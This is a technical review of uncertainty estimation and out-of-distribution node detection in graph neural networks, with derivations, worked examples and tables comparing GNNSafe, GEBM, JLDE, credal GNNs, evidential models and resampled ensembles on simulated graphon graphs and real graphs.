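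$$-\eta\Big[p_y(1-p_y)-\sum_{c\neq y}p_c^2\Big].$$

With two classes, this equals $-\eta(1-p_y)(2p_y-1)$. The energy therefore falls when the true class has a probability above 0.5 and rises when that probability is below 0.5. This supports the argument when applied to training nodes that the network already classifies correctly, but not when applied to unfamiliar nodes, whose energy may fall too.

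### Spreading energy along links

GNNSafe, the detector that Wu and colleagues built on this score, averages each node's energy with that of its neighbours:

$$E_i^{(k)}=\alpha E_i^{(k-1)}+(1-\alpha)\operatorname{mean}\{E_j^{(k-1)}: j \text{ is a neighbour of } i\}.$$

They normally use $\alpha=0.5$ and two steps. The reasoning is that connected nodes tend to come from similar distributions, so averaging should remove errors in individual scores. The example below uses groups of three papers, each linked to the other two in its group.

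| Group | Initial energies | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unfamiliar papers | −3, −3, −7 | −4, −4, −5 | −4.25, −4.25, −4.50 |
| Three familiar papers | −8, −8, −4 | −7, −7, −6 | −6.75, −6.75, −6.50 |
| One unfamiliar paper, then two familiar ones | −3, −8, −8 | −5.50, −6.75, −6.75 | −6.13, −6.44, −6.44 |

In the first two groups, one familiar paper and one unfamiliar paper have misleading scores. The initial energies rank eight of the nine pairs of unfamiliar and familiar papers correctly, and spreading corrects the ninth. In the third group, spreading shrinks the gap between the unfamiliar paper and its neighbours from 5 to 0.31. A familiar paper whose whole neighbourhood has an energy of −6 would keep that score, so after spreading it would rank as less familiar than the unfamiliar paper.

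Wu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Test | Confidence | Energy | Energy after spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, random links | 70.9 | 71.7 | 87.5 |
| Cora, mixed features | 85.4 | 86.2 | 93.4 |
| Cora, left-out classes | 91.4 | 91.4 | 92.8 |
| Photo, left-out classes | 94.0 | 93.8 | 97.4 |
| Twitch, other regions | 33.6 | 51.2 | 66.8 |
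| ogbn-arxiv, later papers | 63.9 | 64.2 | 71.1 |

Except on Twitch, a network of people who stream video games, energy alone is hardly better than confidence, so almost all of the improvement comes from spreading. The largest gain on Cora is in the test with random links. In that test, the unfamiliar nodes form a separate graph and link only to each other, as in the first group of the example, so spreading can't mix them with familiar nodes. In the test with left-out classes, the unfamiliar nodes stay in the same graph as the familiar ones, and the gain is only 1.4 points.

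The Twitch average also combines very different results. The network was trained on German users, and the AUROC after spreading was 87.9% for Russian users, 63.5% for French users and 49.1% for Spanish users, the last being no better than chance. GNNSafe nevertheless became a standard reference, and *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (2025) still described it as the state of the art for nodes.

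In *A Unified Uncertainty Representation for Graph Neural Networks via Doubly-Spectral Stochastic Expansion*, Xu, Regol and colleagues (September 2026) isolated the effect of spreading by computing the energy with and without it from the same trained networks. Each network was a GCN with an added branch that models random variation in the node representations. On Cora, spreading raised the AUROC by 14.5 points for changed links and lowered it by 6.7 points for left-out classes. It helped in nine of 11 tests, with the largest gain on Twitch (18.2 points).

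Xu and colleagues attribute the loss on Cora to smoothing that averages away some of the difference between left-out and familiar classes. This can't be the whole explanation, because spreading added 0.9 points on the same test when they used their new branch without the GCN, and it had added 1.4 points for Wu and colleagues' GCN. The effect of spreading therefore depends on both the network's initial scores and the graph. In their detection experiments, Xu and colleagues also trained the combined network on examples of unfamiliar nodes, which may have left fewer errors for averaging to remove. The ablation used only three runs.

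They also applied spreading to an ensemble of five GCNs. For left-out classes, the ensemble's AUROC was 93.8% on Cora, higher than the 92.8% published for GNNSafe, and 95.0% on Coauthor CS, lower than GNNSafe's 97.2%. They calculated the energy from the members' average logits, so this comparison doesn't test whether disagreement between the members helps.

A more basic objection to spreading is that neighbours may not have similar uncertainty. Xu and Markovich (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation on Graphs with Structure Informed Stochastic Partial Differential Equations*, point out that assuming they do is weak when label informativeness is low, because a neighbour's class reveals little about the node's own. Distant nodes may have more similar uncertainty than adjacent ones. Their model adds random noise during message passing, and a setting controls how far apart two nodes can be and still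 receive correlated noise.

### Three energies in one score

Plain energy can fail for extreme inputs. The logits are a linear function of the final representation, so a representation ten times as large can produce logits about ten times as large. Logits of 3 and 0 give an energy of −3.05, while 30 and 0 give −30. Lower energy marks an input as more familiar, so an input far from all training data can look more familiar than any training node. When researchers replaced node features in CoraML with Gaussian noise, plain energy had an AUROC of 25.7%, meaning it ranked a noisy node as more familiar than a normal one about three times in four. Spreading raised the AUROC to only 35.3%.

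GEBM, the method proposed in *Energy-based Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, corrects this with a penalty for distance from the training data. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the representations $h$ of each class's training nodes and uses

$$\hat E_{i,c}=-z_{i,c}-\gamma\log \mathcal N(h_i\mid\mu_c,\Sigma_c).$$

Far from the data, the first term falls at most linearly with distance, while the second rises with the square of the distance. For example, if the logit grows by 1 per unit of distance $r$, and the variance and $\gamma$ are both 1, the sum is $-r+r^2/2$ plus a constant. Without the constant, the sum is −0.5 at a distance of 1 and 40 at a distance of 10.

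GEBM first runs the trained network without any links, so that each $\hat E_{i,c}$ depends only on the node's own features. It then calculates three energies, where $P$ is the operation that spreads values along links:

$$E^{\text{independent}}=-\log\sum_c e^{-\hat E_c},\qquad E^{\text{local}}=-\log\sum_c e^{P(-\hat E_c)},\qquad E^{\text{group}}=-P\Big(\log\sum_c e^{-\hat E_c}\Big).$$

The local energy spreads the evidence for each class separately and then adds up the classes, while the group energy adds up the classes first. Suppose that a node's score depends on two equally weighted neighbours. If both have evidence scores $-\hat E_c$ of (6, 0), the local and group energies are both −6.00. If the neighbours conflict, with scores of (6, 0) and (0, 6), their average is (3, 3) and the local energy rises to −3.69. The group energy stays at −6.00 because each neighbour still has an energy of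 −6.00 on its own.

The final score is the logarithm of the sum of the three exponentiated energies. This is close to the largest of the three, so a node gets a high score if any one of them is high. The ablation measures the benefits and drawbacks of this approach, again as AUROC in per cent.

| Energy | Left-out classes | Gaussian noise | Few same-class neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.5 | 24.7 | 67.9 |
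| Independent | 79.2 | 99.7 | 63.9 |
| Local | 86.9 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| Group | 91.7 | 62.8 | 68.9 |
| GEBM, all three | 89.7 | 89.8 | 73.1 |

Each of the three energies is the best score for one kind of change, and their combination, GEBM, is second best in every column. GEBM had the best average rank on every dataset tested, so it is useful when the kind of change is unknown. A user who knows which kind to expect would do better with the matching energy.

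GEBM was less sensitive when the unfamiliar nodes were those with low PageRank. Some other methods did well there only because their smoothing pushes any score, good or bad, towards well-connected nodes. GEBM is also meant only for homophilous graphs, since smoothing could give even familiar nodes a high energy when neighbours normally differ.

### What a deeper layer can know

Fuchsgruber and colleagues use mutual information to make their argument about the layers of a network precise. The mutual information $I(Y;Z)$ is the average number of bits by which knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about the class $Y$. In an ordinary network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so

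$$I(Y;Z^{(i+1)})\le I(Y;Z^{(i)}).$$

This is the data processing inequality. If one layer of an image classifier discards colour, no later layer can recover it.

For a GNN, let $G$ be the original data of all nodes within $i$ links of the node in question, and $G^+$ the data of the nodes exactly $i+1$ links away. Let $Z$ and $Z^+$ be the node's representations after $i$ and $i+1$ layers. Fuchsgruber and colleagues prove that

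$$I(Y;Z^+)=I(Y;Z)-\Delta_{\text{loss}}+\Delta_{\text{gain}},$$

with

$$\Delta_{\text{loss}}=I(Y;G\mid Z^+)-I(Y;G\mid Z),\qquad \Delta_{\text{gain}}=I(Y;G^+\mid G)-I(Y;G^+\mid G,Z^+).$$

A vertical bar means "given". $I(Y;G\mid Z)$ is the information about the class that $G$ contains but $Z$ lacks, and $\Delta_{\text{loss}}$ measures how much more of this information is missing after the next layer. $\Delta_{\text{loss}}$ can be negative, because neighbours may return information that the node had lost. $\Delta_{\text{gain}}$ is never negative. Its first part is the information that the newly reached nodes add to $G$, and its second is the portion of this that the new representation does not keep.

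The proof counts the total information in $G$ and $G^+$ in two ways. Since $Z$ depends only on $G$, the total is

$$I(Y;G,G^+)=I(Y;Z)+I(Y;G\mid Z)+I(Y;G^+\mid G).$$

Since $Z^+$ depends only on $G$ and $G^+$, it is also

$$I(Y;G,G^+)=I(Y;Z^+)+I(Y;G\mid Z^+)+I(Y;G^+\mid G,Z^+).$$

Setting the two right-hand sides equal and solving for $I(Y;Z^+)$ gives the result.

Two linked papers, A and B, illustrate both terms. Suppose each layer replaces a paper's representation with its neighbour's. If A's words determine A's class (1 bit) and B's words are unrelated to it, A's representation starts with 1 bit about A's class, has none after one layer, and has 1 bit again after two, when A's own words return through B. This recovery is a negative loss. If instead B's words determined A's class and A's words were irrelevant, A's representation would start with no information about the class and gain 1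 bit in the first layer.

How large the gain can be depends on how much the new nodes repeat. Fuchsgruber and colleagues define information homophily as the information about the class that the new nodes share with those already in reach:

$$h=I(G^+;G)-I(G^+;G\mid Y).$$

It follows that

$$\Delta_{\text{gain}}\le I(Y;G^+\mid G)=I(Y;G^+)-h.$$

If the new nodes carry 1 bit about the class and share 0.9 bits of it with the nodes already in reach, the next layer can gain at most 0.1 bits. With $h=0.2$, it can gain up to 0.8 bits. When $h$ is high, deeper layers mostly repeat what the node already has, so the last layer is usually enough. When $h$ is low, each layer can add new information but may also lose some that an earlier layer had, so a score based on one layer would miss part of it. All the layers together contain at least as much information as any one of them.

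This argument applies to heterophilous graphs only if their information homophily is low, which isn't always true. If physics papers cite only biology papers and vice versa, but a paper's words determine its class, its neighbours' words only repeat that information, so $h$ is 1 bit and the possible gain is zero. The equation also concerns only information about known classes, while a detector needs to recognise unusual inputs. The phrase "actor critic" from the previous section may reveal an unseen subject without helping to distinguish the known ones, and the theory doesn't require any layer to keep it.

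### Measuring familiarity across all layers

Fuchsgruber and colleagues call their score joint latent density estimation (JLDE). With $z_v=[z_v^{(1)},\dots,z_v^{(L)}]$ as the joined representations of node $v$, the score is the sum of the distances to the $k$ nearest training nodes:

$$u(v)=\sum_{w\,\in\,k\text{ nearest}}\lVert z_v-z_w\rVert.$$

A large total indicates an unfamiliar node. Joining the layers differs from scoring each layer separately and averaging the scores. Suppose two layers each output one number, and every training node has the values (1, −1) or (−1, 1). A new node with (1, 1) matches some training node in each layer, so the average of the separate distances is zero. The joint distance to the nearest training node is 2, because no training node has this combination.

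The main tests used a GCN adapted to heterophilous graphs, for example with connections that carry a node's own representation past each layer. The table shows the AUROC, in per cent, of each method's epistemic score at detecting nodes from left-out classes.

| Score | Roman-Empire (heterophilous) | Amazon-ratings (heterophilous) | CoraML (homophilous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain energy | 72.5 | 48.9 | 76.0 |
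| GNNSafe | 64.8 | 48.0 | 80.7 |
| GEBM | 53.6 | 49.9 | 81.4 |
| Ensemble of ten | 76.2 | 57.9 | 81.4 |
| JLDE | 76.9 | 61.2 | 80.8 |

Spreading helps on CoraML but hurts on Roman-Empire, where it brings GEBM close to chance. JLDE avoids this loss. It beats the ensemble on Roman-Empire by only 0.7 points, but it needs one trained network instead of ten. When Fuchsgruber and colleagues varied which layers they used, joining all of them worked best on both heterophilous graphs, while the last layer alone did equally well on CoraML, as their theory predicts.

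JLDE's advantage is larger for small feature changes on Roman-Empire, where its AUROC was 93.8%, compared with 81.3% for plain energy and 78.2% for the ensemble. On CoraML, none of the three methods exceeded 55%, so they can barely detect a paper made of random words drawn at their usual frequencies.

On two other heterophilous graphs, GEBM ranked close to JLDE when results were averaged over four types of network and all the changes tested. It was slightly ahead on Chameleon and slightly behind on Squirrel. A low share of same-class neighbours therefore isn't enough to predict that smoothing will fail.

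The choice of network can also matter more than the choice of score. On CoraML, the evidence model of Zhao and colleagues reached 87.2%, well above every score in the table. In the earlier GEBM experiments, plain energy from an ordinary GCN reached 89.9% for left-out classes on CoraML, 14 points more than in this comparison. The protocols differed, so AUROC figures from different papers can't be combined into one ranking.

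### Sets of probability vectors

Tolloso and Bacciu (2025), in *Credal Graph Neural Networks*, represent uncertainty as a set of plausible probability vectors, called a credal set. Their network outputs a midpoint $m_c$ and a half-width $r_c$ for each class's logit. The lowest probability of a class combines its own lowest logit with the highest logits of the others:

$$q_c^{\text{low}}=\frac{e^{m_c-r_c}}{e^{m_c-r_c}+\sum_{k\neq c}e^{m_k+r_k}}.$$

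A class's probability is highest when its own logit is at the top of its interval and the other logits are at the bottom of theirs, and lowest when these positions are reversed. For two classes whose logit intervals have midpoints of 1 and 0 and half-widths of 0.5, the first class has a probability between 0.50 and 0.88. Half-widths of 2 widen this range to between 0.05 and 0.99.

Total uncertainty is the highest entropy of any vector in the set, aleatoric uncertainty is the lowest, and epistemic uncertainty is the difference. Both sets in the example have a total uncertainty of 1 bit, since both include the vector of equal probabilities. The epistemic part is 0.47 bits for the narrow set and 0.94 bits for the wide one. This definition addresses one of Wimmer and colleagues' objections to the usual entropy split. If every probability between 0 and 1 is possible, epistemic uncertainty is the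 full 1 bit, compared with 0.28 bits under the usual split.

Widening a set of distributions can never raise the lowest entropy in it, so more epistemic uncertainty often comes with less aleatoric uncertainty. In the example, the aleatoric part falls from 0.53 to 0.06 bits, although the randomness of the class has not changed.

The full model, CredalLJ, feeds the node's original features and its representations from all layers into the final credal layer. Tolloso and Bacciu compared it with a version that uses only the last layer and with a nearest-neighbour score over all layers, which is similar to JLDE. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for left-out classes. Where there are two numbers, the first is for aleatoric and the second for epistemic uncertainty.

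| Method | Chameleon | Squirrel | ArXiv | Patents | Coauthor | Reddit2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 58.3 | 44.5 | 50.2 | 43.3 | 94.5 | 43.9 |
| GNNSafe | 50.4 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 27.4 | 94.8 | 62.0 |
| Ensemble | 74.0 / 30.2 | 58.3 / 59.1 | 58.2 / 65.5 | 48.2 / 60.4 | 95.3 / 94.8 | 58.8 / 72.1 |
| Nearest neighbours, all layers | 70.1 | 71.1 | 45.4 | 46.7 | 32.4 | 36.6 |
| Credal, last layer | 76.3 / 67.3 | 75.0 / 65.9 | 64.7 / 65.7 | 68.9 / 69.7 | 74.8 / 50.7 | 70.6 / 69.4 |
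| CredalLJ | 72.4 / 77.7 | 73.9 / 77.0 | 65.8 / 63.8 | 70.8 / 60.1 | 86.6 / 70.9 | 66.4 / 67.3 |

Tolloso and Bacciu classify the first four graphs as heterophilous and the last two as homophilous. CredalLJ has the highest AUROC on all four heterophilous graphs, but only if the user picks the better of its two scores for each graph. The better score was the epistemic one on Chameleon and Squirrel and the aleatoric one on ArXiv and Patents. With the epistemic score on every graph, CredalLJ scores slightly below the ensemble on ArXiv and Patents. Choosing the right score in advance would require examples of unfamiliar nodes, which a user may not have.

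The version that uses only the last layer scores within 2 points of CredalLJ's best on all four heterophilous graphs, so most of the improvement on those graphs seems to come from the credal layer and its training. On Coauthor, CredalLJ scores almost 9 points below the ensemble.

The nearest-neighbour results don't fit well with those for JLDE. Fuchsgruber and colleagues found that JLDE matched other methods on homophilous graphs, but the nearest-neighbour score did much worse than chance on Coauthor, which is homophilous. Using all layers therefore doesn't guarantee a good score. The cause of the mismatch is unclear because the two teams used different networks and graphs.

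An AUROC far below 50% still contains information. Reversing GNNSafe's ranking on Patents would give an AUROC of 72.7%, higher than any method in the table. On that dataset, nodes from left-out classes systematically look more familiar after spreading than nodes from known classes. A user without examples of unfamiliar nodes can't tell whether to reverse the ranking.

### Using a detection score in practice

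A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. In the random-links test on Cora, GNNSafe's AUROC was 87.5%, but a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar nodes also accepted 73% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of 10,000 new papers were unfamiliar, that threshold would flag 27 of them along with 495 familiar papers, so only about one in 19 flagged papers would be unfamiliar.

On a graph, a threshold set beforehand may also stop working when unfamiliar nodes arrive. In the third group of the GNNSafe example, the unfamiliar paper raises the energy of the two familiar papers from −8 to −6.44, so a threshold of −7 would flag both familiar papers.

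The scores also have no natural scale, so an energy of −6 or a JLDE distance of 3 doesn't correspond to a probability of error. GEBM and JLDE don't improve calibration, because they leave the network's predicted probabilities unchanged. A user would still need a correction such as temperature scaling to get meaningful confidence values.

Finding unfamiliar nodes is also different from finding wrong predictions. A paper between physics and biology may use familiar words and cite familiar papers but be hard to classify. A network may also correctly classify a physics paper with an unusual vocabulary because of its citations. In the experiments with both GEBM and JLDE, aleatoric scores, such as the confidence of a single network, identified misclassified nodes better than epistemic scores did.

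## Simulated graphs that grow

Detection tests on one fixed graph can't show whether epistemic uncertainty falls as a model gets more information. With independent inputs, researchers can test this directly by training the same model on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples.

Theory also predicts how fast the uncertainty should fall. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, proved that under standard conditions the mutual information for a test input approaches

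$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_k\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $p_k$ is the true probability of class $k$, and $\sigma_k^2/n$ is the variance of the estimate of $p_k$. For a coin with an unknown chance of heads, the sum equals 1. Epistemic uncertainty is then about 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.0005 nats after 1,000.

### What counts as more data

It isn't obvious what $n$ should be for a graph. Krivitsky and Kolaczyk (2011), in *On the Question of Effective Sample Size in Network Modeling*, report that researchers at a 2010 workshop gave three answers: the number of pairs of nodes, the number of nodes, or one. Krivitsky and Kolaczyk found that the answer depends on how the graph grows. If every pair of nodes links with the same fixed probability, doubling the number of nodes gives about four times as much information about that probability. If the average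 number of links per node stays fixed, doubling the number of nodes only doubles the information.

A larger graph may also come from a different process, and its extra nodes may then provide little information about the original process. Shalizi and Rinaldo (2011), in *Consistency under sampling of exponential random graph models*, studied projectivity, a condition that rules this out. A graph model is projective if generating a large graph and keeping only the first $n$ nodes gives the same distribution as generating $n$ nodes directly, with the same parameters. Models of independent data always have this property. So does a graph model that links every pair with probability 0.1, because an extra node doesn't affect the existing pairs.

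Exponential random graph models are popular in research on social networks, but in many of them, adding a node changes the distribution of links among the existing nodes. These models make a graph more or less likely according to how many links, triangles or other patterns it contains. Suppose a model makes a graph five times as likely for each triangle, and all graphs are otherwise equally likely. With two nodes, no triangle is possible, so the nodes link with probability 1/2. With three nodes, there are eight possible graphs. The triangle has weight 5 and the other seven have weight 1, for a total of 12. The first two nodes link in four of the eight graphs, including the triangle, so adding the third node raises their probability of linking to (3 + 5)/12 = 2/3.

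More data can sometimes improve the parameter estimates of a model that isn't projective. Shalizi and Rinaldo conclude otherwise, but *A note on the role of projectivity in likelihood-based inference* (Schweinberger, Krivitsky and Butts, 2017) gives a counterexample. The probability of a link in its model falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so the model isn't projective, yet the estimate of the size-independent parameter still converges to the true value. Projectivity does, however, make it clear what it means to observe more of the same process.

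### A test with nested graphs

Meneghini and colleagues built their test on graphons, a flexible family of projective models. Each node $i$ gets a hidden position $u_i$, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and nodes $i$ and $j$ link with probability $W(u_i,u_j)$, where the function $W$ is the graphon. A new node gets its own position and doesn't affect whether earlier nodes link to each other.

The simulated graphs come from two graphons. In the decay process, nodes at positions $u_i$ and $u_j$ link with probability $W=\exp(-15\,|u_i-u_j|)$, which is 0.74 for nodes 0.02 apart and 0.05 for nodes 0.2 apart. The block process divides the nodes into seven groups and links pairs with probability about 0.85 within a group and 0.02 between groups. In both processes, a node's position determines the probabilities of seven classes and influences 12 noisy features. Classes are more ambiguous near the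 boundaries, so some aleatoric uncertainty remains however large the graph becomes.

For each process, they generated 20 graphs of 10,000 nodes and took the first 500, 910, 1,657, 3,017 and 5,493 nodes of each as smaller versions. They labelled 5% of the nodes for training and kept earlier training nodes as the graph grew, so the number of training labels rose from 25 to 500. At every size they retrained the models and measured mean epistemic uncertainty on the test nodes.

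They call a method consistent if its expected epistemic uncertainty never increases as the graph grows, decreases at some point, and approaches zero as the predictions converge to the correct class probabilities. The last condition excludes methods that become certain of the wrong probabilities.

### Why evidence models stay uncertain

In the training loss of GPN and its relatives, a setting $\lambda$ controls the strength of the term that rewards spread-out distributions. Let $Q$ be the distribution over class-probability vectors $\theta$ that the model outputs for a node, and let $p$ be the node's true class probabilities. Averaged over the possible labels, the loss is

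$$-\sum_k p_k\,\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln\theta_k]-\lambda H(Q).$$

Since $H(Q)=-\mathbb{E}_Q[\ln Q(\theta)]$, this equals

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_Q\bigg[\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{\prod_k\theta_k^{p_k/\lambda}}\bigg].$$

Apart from a constant, this is $\lambda$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $Q$ and the distribution whose density is proportional to $\prod_k\theta_k^{p_k/\lambda}$. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The best possible output is therefore a Dirichlet distribution with parameters

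$$\alpha_k=1+\frac{p_k}{\lambda}.$$

This formula doesn't include the number of nodes or labels. For $p=(0.7,0.3)$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the best output is Dirichlet (71, 31) whether the graph has 500 nodes or 10,000. That would be right after exactly 100 observations, but a model that counted observations would have parameters of about (701, 301) after 1,000. The table shows that the setting of $\lambda$ determines the uncertainty. Values are in nats, and the true aleatoric uncertainty is 0.61.

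| $\lambda$ | Best output | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.7, 1.3) | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | (8, 4) | 0.60 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | (71, 31) | 0.61 | 0.0049 |
| 0.001 | (701, 301) | 0.61 | 0.0005 |

Removing the reward for spread doesn't solve the problem. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) shows that a flexible enough network can then minimise its loss by putting all the probability on a single vector, so epistemic uncertainty disappears even when data are scarce.

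The graph doesn't cause this failure, since *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu and colleagues, 2024) derived the same optimum for independent inputs. In that paper's experiments, the epistemic uncertainty of evidence models stayed almost constant as the training set grew, even though accuracy improved. Meneghini and colleagues extended the derivation to nodes by letting $p$ depend on the features and links of the whole graph.

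The result applies directly to GPN and CUQ-GNN. LOP-GPN mixes several Dirichlet distributions, and at the optimum the parameters of each one sum to $K+1/\lambda$ for $K$ classes. Each distribution therefore has some epistemic uncertainty, and differences between them can only add to it.

The kernel-based model of Zhao and colleagues differs because it pulls each node's output towards a target that counts nearby labelled nodes, and this count can grow. In the decay process, the average node has about 62 neighbours in the smallest graph and 1,245 in the largest. With 5% of them labelled, the average node has about 3 labelled neighbours in the smallest graph and 62 in the largest. If each contributes 0.24 counts, as in the earlier example, direct neighbours add 0.7 counts in the smallest graph and 15 in the largest. In a sparse graph where nodes keep an average of four neighbours, direct neighbours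 would still add only about 0.05 counts as the graph grew.

Even when the evidence grows, the model's uncertainty may shrink while its class probabilities remain wrong. For example, if a node's true probabilities are (0.7, 0.3) but 60% of the distance-weighted labels around it belong to the first class, its target converges to (0.6, 0.4). The model also uses dropout at test time, which makes its predictions vary, and this variation may not disappear with more data.

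The simulations broadly matched the theory. On the decay process, epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly flat for GPN, its distance-penalised versions, LOP-GPN and CUQ-GNN, while for the two kernel-based models it fell but remained well above zero. Changing $\lambda$ considerably changed the aleatoric estimates for the same 10,000-node graph.

Some of the flat curves are weak evidence, however, because the models had barely learned the task. GPN's average accuracy on the decay process was 55.5%, and one distance-penalised version reached 15.8%, close to the 14.3% expected from guessing among seven classes. CUQ-GNN with an APPNP network provides the clearest evidence, because it classified 94.0% of nodes correctly but still showed no clear fall in epistemic uncertainty.

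### Training on resampled graphs

The evidence models in these tests are trained once, on one graph, without any measurement of how much their predictions would change if the same process had produced a different graph. The bootstrap estimates this variation by resampling the data and retraining. For independent inputs, Jain and Bates proved that under suitable conditions the bootstrap estimate of epistemic uncertainty converges to the mutual information from an exact Bayesian calculation.

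Resampling a graph is harder, because randomly dropping nodes or links thins it out and disrupts its structure. Jeong and Donnat (2025), in *LOBSTUR*, instead estimate the probability of each link from similar nodes. Meneghini and colleagues adapted their method as follows:

1. For each node, find the 20 most similar nodes.
2. Estimate the probability that node A links to node B by the share of A's 20 similar nodes that link to B. Do the same from B's side and average the two.
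3. Draw every link independently with its estimated probability.

If 6 of the 20 nodes similar to A link to B, and 8 of the 20 nodes similar to B link to A, the estimates are 0.30 and 0.40. A and B then link in about 35% of the new graphs, whether or not they link in the original.

Meneghini and colleagues drew 25 new graphs this way and trained four networks from different random starts on each, for a total of 100. With four starts per graph, they can split epistemic uncertainty into two sources. Let $\bar\theta_b$ be the average prediction of the four networks trained on graph $b$, and $\bar\theta$ the average of all 100. Then

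$$\text{epistemic}=\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)-\frac{1}{25}\sum_b H(\bar\theta_b)}_{\text{resampling}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{25}\sum_b\Big[H(\bar\theta_b)-\frac14\sum_s H(\theta_{b,s})\Big]}_{\text{random starts}}.$$

As a smaller example, suppose there are two graphs and two starts. The networks trained on one graph give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for a class, and those trained on the other give 0.5 and 0.3. The averages for the two graphs are 0.8 and 0.4, and the difference between them contributes 0.086 nats. The differences between starts on the same graph contribute 0.027 nats, so the total is 0.113 nats.

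On the simulated graphs, the parts due to resampling and to random starts were similar in size. In Jain and Bates's experiments on independent inputs, random starts contributed more than resampling, which may explain why ordinary ensembles work well there. The split slightly overstates the effect of resampling because an average of only four networks still varies by chance. Even if all 25 graphs were identical, the resampling part would be about a third as large as the part due to random starts.

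The table shows how much epistemic uncertainty fell as graph size increased from 500 to 10,000 nodes. It also gives accuracy, averaged over graph sizes, for an ordinary ensemble of ten networks trained on the original graph and for the ensemble trained on resampled graphs.

| Network | Process | Fall in epistemic uncertainty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Decay | 94% | 90.2% | 93.2% |
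| APPNP | Decay | 91% | 80.8% | 94.6% |
| GAT | Decay | 61% | 73.1% | 93.1% |
| GCN | Blocks | 94% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| APPNP | Blocks | 92% | 70.4% | 81.6% |
| GAT | Blocks | 34% | 77.2% | 83.0% |

The numbers of nodes and labels both grew 20-fold, so uncertainty proportional to $1/n$ would fall by 95%. The uncertainty of GCN and APPNP came close to this. The GAT's uncertainty fell less and, on the block process, rose again after an initial drop, mainly because the predictions of networks trained from different initializations continued to differ.

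Disagreement within ordinary ensembles did not fall consistently for either process as the amount of data grew. Vieira and colleagues had found that such ensembles disagree too little on real graphs.

It is less clear that resampling itself causes the improvement. The largest decay graphs and their resampled versions have nearly the same number of links, clustering and homophily, so four networks trained on one resampled graph should disagree about as much as networks trained on the original. Yet disagreement between networks trained from different starts shrank with graph size on the resampled graphs but not on the originals. Meneghini and colleagues take this as a benefit of resampling, but the large differences in accuracy suggest that something else also changed.

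One possible explanation is the information used for resampling. In the simulations, Meneghini and colleagues identified similar nodes by their true hidden positions, which also determine the class probabilities. The resampled graphs may therefore contain information about the classes that the ordinary ensembles did not have. Repeating the experiment with similarities estimated from the observed links would test this.

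The resampling also leaves features and labels unchanged, so it doesn't measure how predictions would vary if the 25 training nodes in the smallest graph had received different labels. With so few labels, this could be a large source of uncertainty.

### Comparison with truly new graphs

In a simulation, researchers can draw new graphs from the real process and check what predictions the resampled graphs should have produced. Meneghini and colleagues measured the distance between the distributions of predictions from the new and resampled graphs, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum).

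| Network | Decay, 500 nodes | Decay, 10,000 nodes | Blocks, 500 nodes | Blocks, 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| APPNP | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| GAT | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.45 |

They describe the distances for GCN and APPNP on the decay process as small, but with two classes, a distance of 0.21 corresponds to moving a probability from 0.90 to 0.69. If both distributions converged to the correct probabilities, the distance would also approach zero, but it doesn't for any of the networks. Either the networks trained on truly new graphs still disagree with one another at 10,000 nodes, or the two groups are converging to different probabilities. The 94% fall therefore shows that the GCNs increasingly agree, but not that they agree on the right probabilities.

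### Shrinking uncertainty and detection

A score that shrinks with more data does not necessarily detect unfamiliar nodes well. Meneghini and colleagues also tested detection on PubMed, using left-out classes and two kinds of random features. The table gives the AUROC in per cent, first for aleatoric and then for epistemic uncertainty.

| Model | Left-out classes | Random zeros and ones | Gaussian noise |
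|---|---|---|---|
| GPN | 73.0 / 76.9 | 59.3 / 63.8 | 56.0 / 64.2 |
| LOP-GPN | 78.1 / 65.1 | 44.6 / 68.9 | 58.8 / 76.7 |
| CUQ-GNN with a GCN | 71.7 / 59.1 | 61.3 / 55.4 | 85.8 / 94.5 |
| Kernel-based model | 62.7 / 50.0 | 67.9 / 28.8 | 0.1 / 100.0 |
| Ordinary GCN ensemble | 72.8 / 73.3 | 69.6 / 60.4 | 8.3 / 37.5 |
| Resampled GCN ensemble | 62.6 / 56.8 | 64.9 / 51.4 | 6.0 / 78.0 |

Epistemic uncertainty was the best score for detecting Gaussian noise in all nine evidence models tested, but it was best for left-out classes in only three and for random zeros and ones in four. The kernel-based model's epistemic score detects Gaussian noise perfectly but does no better than chance on left-out classes.

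The resampled ensemble had a much lower epistemic AUROC for left-out classes than the ordinary one, perhaps partly because resampling works less well on real graphs, where the hidden positions are unknown. Meneghini and colleagues instead measured similarity by the proportion of neighbours that two nodes share. On PubMed, this raised the number of links from 44,324 to about 60,900 and lowered edge homophily from 0.80 to 0.70. Edge homophily fell further on CiteSeer, from 0.74 to 0.45. Jeong and Donnat's own version kept the number of links in Cora nearly unchanged but reduced its clustering coefficient from 0.24 to 0.05.

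### From simulated to real graphs

Real networks also grow differently from the simulated ones. In both simulated processes, a node links to a fixed share of all other nodes, around 12% to 14%, so its number of neighbours rises in proportion to the size of the graph. By contrast, a paper in Cora has about four neighbours. Krivitsky and Kolaczyk's results suggest that information accumulates more slowly in sparse graphs, so the falls of more than 90% may not carry over to them. Many models of sparse graphs are also outside the framework because they aren't projective. Both simulated processes are also homophilous.

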